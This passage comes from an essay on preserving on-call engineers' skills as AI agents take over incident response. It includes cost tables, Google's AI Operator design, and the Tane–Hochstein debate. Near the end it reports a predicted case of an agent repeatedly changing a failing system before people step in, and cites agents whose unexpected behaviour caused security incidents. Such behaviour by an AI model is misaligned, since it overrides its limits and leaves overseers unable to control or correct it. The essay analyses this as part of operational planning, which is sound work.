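| Some routine incidents go to people | Tomašev and colleagues propose it; Google does something similar to measure a tool | Diagnosis | Some incidents last longer |
| Written diagnosis before the agent's | Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose it for reviewers generally | Forming and defending a hypothesis | A hurried guess would satisfy the rule |
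| Routing by stage of learning | Tomašev and colleagues propose it | Tasks just beyond current ability | Someone must track each engineer's skills |

No company appears to have published results from using any of these to preserve on-call engineers' skills. The closest evidence is the laboratory finding that 10 minutes of manual control made people better at monitoring soon afterwards.

Many teams already have a temporary version of this arrangement. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, recommends introducing an agent in a "shadow phase", in which it receives the same information as the engineers but applies no fixes, so engineers still respond to every incident. A team could keep the agent in shadow mode for some incidents after it has proved reliable on the rest, as long as engineers didn't read its answer first.

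### What reserving incidents costs

Suppose the team of eight wants each engineer to diagnose one incident a month. No study shows that one is enough, so this is only a starting point. If the agent resolves 90% of the 24 incidents, it escalates 2.4 and fixes 21.6. The escalated incidents provide 2.4 of the eight diagnoses the team wants, and the other 5.6 have to come from the routine ones:

(8 − 2.4) / (24 − 2.4) = 5.6 / 21.6 ≈ 26%

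This is more than the occasional task Tomašev and colleagues have in mind. The agent would resolve 67% of all incidents instead of 90%. To give people the same number of incidents through agent-free shifts, the team would have to turn the agent off for about eight days a month.

If each reserved incident lasts 30 minutes longer than it would have with the agent, the team adds 5.6 × 30 = 168 minutes of incident time a month. The table repeats the calculation for other agents. Its last column shows how much the practice would have to shorten each escalated incident to keep total incident time the same.

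| Share the agent could resolve | Escalated per month | Reserved per month | Share of routine incidents reserved | Added time per month | Saving needed per escalated incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0 min | None |
| 75% | 6 | 2 | 11% | 60 min | 10 min |
| 90% | 2.4 | 5.6 | 26% | 168 min | 70 min |
| 95% | 1.2 | 6.8 | 30% | 204 min | 170 min |
| 99% | 0.24 | 7.8 | 33% | 233 min | 970 min |

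The added time levels off as agents improve, because the team never needs more than eight diagnoses a month. But fewer incidents are escalated, so practice has to save more time on each one to offset the added time. If agents resolve 99% of incidents, practice would have to save about 16 hours per escalated incident.

Those figures are based on every minute of every incident being equally harmful, which is rarely true. If reserved incidents affect 1% of requests and escalated ones affect 20%, a minute of an escalated incident does 20 times as much harm. The saving needed at 90% then falls from 70 minutes to 3.5, and at 99% from 970 minutes to about 49. Reserving incidents is therefore much easier to justify if a team picks minor ones.

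The team's uptime target also limits how much extra incident time it can accept. An extra 168 minutes a month is 504 a quarter, and a 99.99% target allows only about 13 minutes of full downtime a quarter. If each reserved incident affected 1% of requests, the extra time would equal about five minutes of full downtime, more than a third of that allowance. A 99.9% target allows about 130 minutes, so five minutes is easier to accept. The best incidents to reserve are failures that users don't notice, such as a crashed job with healthy copies elsewhere. A team shouldn't reserve an incident that could lose data, expose private information or spread quickly.

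Reserving incidents for people takes a modest amount of engineers' time. If each reserved incident takes 40 minutes, as routine ones did in the earlier example, each engineer spends an average of 28 minutes a month on them. If each takes six hours, which is Google's figure including the postmortem and bug fixes, the average is 4.2 hours a month, although the team would have to do some of that work anyway.

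Scheduling may be harder, because teams don't want to wake an engineer for a failure the agent could have fixed. If incidents arrived evenly around the clock, only about 5.1 of the 21.6 routine ones each month would fall within a 40-hour working week, so even reserving all of those would leave the team slightly short of the 5.6 it needs. More failures may occur during working hours, though, when engineers release more changes. The team also has to assign incidents deliberately, since by chance one engineer could get three and another none. It should vary the failures each engineer gets, because an engineer learns very little from fixing five full disks in a row.

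A team could reduce the harm to users by letting the agent mitigate the incident first and asking an engineer to diagnose it afterwards from the saved evidence. This works well when the agent drains traffic, which reveals little about the cause. A rollback gives away much of the diagnosis, because the engineer can infer that the agent suspected a recent change.

Another option is a time limit, in which the agent investigates as usual but hides its diagnosis for 15 minutes or until the failure starts to spread. This caps the added delay at 84 minutes a month, half the original figure. The hidden investigation also protects against misclassification, since the agent may wrongly judge an incident to be routine before anyone knows its cause.

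### The case for letting agents respond first

The case against reserving incidents is that it makes users wait so that engineers can practice work that AI agents now do better. A customer whose payment fails during the extra 30 minutes benefits only if the practice later shortens an outage that affects them.

Google has long seen its need for human responders as partly a result of unfinished automation. *On-Call*, a chapter in an earlier companion to the new handbook, says escalations need people because most of Google's SRE teams have not fully automated their operational tasks. Papapanagiotou and colleagues go further, calling it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills that can't scale, and want engineers to become architects of AI safety. Their reason is that they want to hold the cost of operations steady while development speeds up as much as fourfold, which is impossible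 if human work grows with the number of changes.

They make a similar argument about code review. Engineers who try to read every line of four to ten times as much code will get tired and start approving it without thinking. Google would rather have them review designs and policies, and have a separate AI agent test the code that the first agent wrote. By the same logic, a second agent that challenges every diagnosis might catch more errors than an engineer who diagnosed only one incident last month. Cognition already sells an agent that works this way.

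Boris Tane, a software engineer who is building a company to put agents on call, makes the broadest case. Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that companies designed on-call work around scarce human attention. They set alert thresholds high to limit how often they wake engineers, and they write runbooks so that people without expert knowledge can respond. Agents' attention is much less scarce, so a company could run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty and notice, for example, that the slowest requests have become 3% slower. People would otherwise ignore such a small change until it grew into an outage.

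In Tane's design, the agent tests several explanations at once, writes a fix and presents it with the evidence. The engineer then accepts or rejects the fix. The agent would page someone only for a new kind of problem. It would also examine each code change before release, for example by checking whether a database update would lock a table that customers are using. Preventing an outage is better for users than having a well-practiced engineer repair it.

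Agents are also improving quickly. Devin Oncall scored perfectly on a benchmark where the previous generation solved 50–60%, so the set of failures that need people may shrink further. If it shrinks faster than engineers' skills fade, reserving incidents for people will have left users somewhat worse off and prepared engineers for incidents that never reach them. The table's last row shows how weak the argument for reserving incidents could become.

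An engineer could instead spend the half hour removing a cause of outages. That would help users every day afterwards, and she might learn as much about the service as she would from diagnosing another failure.

This case is strong for well-understood failures and for mitigation steps that software can perform safely. Engineers don't need to practice draining traffic by hand if the only supported way to drain it is an automated tool. Tane's argument about approval is weaker. He expects engineers to move from doing the work to judging it, which assumes they can keep judging it well after they stop doing it. The laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt that, although nobody has tested it on engineers.

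In his suggested trial, a team picks its noisiest alert, has the agent post its assessment before any engineer looks, and counts over two weeks how often the engineers reach a different conclusion. This wouldn't settle the matter, because engineers who have read the agent's answer are more likely to agree with it. The noisiest alert may also be nearly all false alarms. If 39 of 40 were false, an agent that always reported a false alarm would be right 97.5% of the time and miss the only real failure. Having engineers write their conclusions before they read the agent's would make the trial fairer and give them some practice. The team should also include alerts that are often real.

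### Where Google's design still needs experts

Google's system still needs people to approve risky actions, take over incidents that AI Operator can't solve, and pause the agents in a catastrophic outage. These are among the hardest situations an engineer could face, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how engineers who spend their time on policies and evaluations will stay ready for them.

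People also produce the data that Google uses to judge its agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of this data. Software labels the Bronze incidents by rules of thumb. It also labels the Silver incidents, which Google calibrates using Gold incidents that human experts have verified. Google lets an agent act alone on a type of incident only after sustained success against the Gold data.

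If reviewers get worse at diagnosis, the agent can look more accurate than it is. Suppose an agent is right about 95 of 100 incidents, and reviewers accept every correct answer. Reviewers who catch four of the five errors would record an accuracy of 96%, while less skilled reviewers who catch only two would record 98%. If the company required 97% before letting the agent act alone, the agent would qualify only with the less skilled reviewers.

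Google's process offers some protection. Reviewers can work without the pressure of an outage, and they often know which fix ended it. When engineers close an incident, they also confirm or correct the record of what they did, while they still remember it. Reviewing old incidents carefully is practice at diagnosis, so the experts who verify Gold data may keep more of their skill than colleagues who only approve proposals. Google could spread this benefit by rotating the reviews among all its on-call engineers.

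The agents also learn from people. AI Operator's reasoning follows examples of how experts investigated similar incidents, and another Google system reconstructs those investigations from chat messages, notes and commands. As agents take over more incidents, engineers will produce fewer new examples, and the old ones will describe a service that has since changed. Reserved incidents would supply new examples as well as give engineers practice, so even a company that cares only about improving its agents might want to reserve some.

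Google's argument about scale also implies that teams with more incidents have less need to reserve them. If the team of eight had four times as many incidents and its agent still resolved 90%, the agent would escalate 9.6 a month, more than one per engineer, and the team would not need to reserve any. Reserving incidents makes the most sense for a service with few failures and a very capable agent, but that is also where the saving needed from each escalated incident is largest. The case for reserving them there depends on how severe those rare incidents are.

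### Hochstein's reply to Tane

The day after Tane's essay appeared, Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, published a reply, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). He accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but doubts that they will always call a person before doing damage. He fears an incident in which an agent tries to fix a complex failure, makes it worse, and keeps trying. Engineers would join only after several failed attempts, and might have to work against an agent that is still changing the system.

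Hochstein bases this on how control systems work. A controller must be complex to handle many different situations, which is why a capable AI agent suits the job. But that complexity makes the system harder for people to understand when it fails. He also cites an OpenAI talk about agents whose unexpected behavior led to security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He expects more capable agents to be harder to predict, because they won't necessarily pursue a goal the way a person would.

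His scenario is a prediction, and he describes no operations incident in which it has happened. It is plausible because Tane's plan relies on the agent to detect when it can't solve a problem, and an agent that settles on the first plausible cause won't detect that. AI Operator also investigates again and forms a new plan if its first fix fails, so in principle it could make several changes before a person joins.

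Google's safeguards would prevent some of this, since they limit how fast agents can act and let engineers stop an agent that is interfering with their work. But stopping the agent wouldn't undo its changes, and the engineers would still have to distinguish the effects of those changes from the original failure.

Reserved incidents are poor preparation for taking over after an agent has tried several fixes, because engineers usually get them before an agent has changed anything. A team could prepare its engineers better by having the agent page someone after one failed fix. If first fixes failed in 20% of the 24 monthly incidents, the agent would pass engineers 4.8 incidents a month instead of 2.4, and the number the team had to reserve would fall from 5.6 to 3.2. Some of the extra pages would come at night, for problems that the agent's second attempt would have fixed. But engineers would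 regularly practice separating a fault from the effects of one failed fix before they had to separate it from the effects of five.
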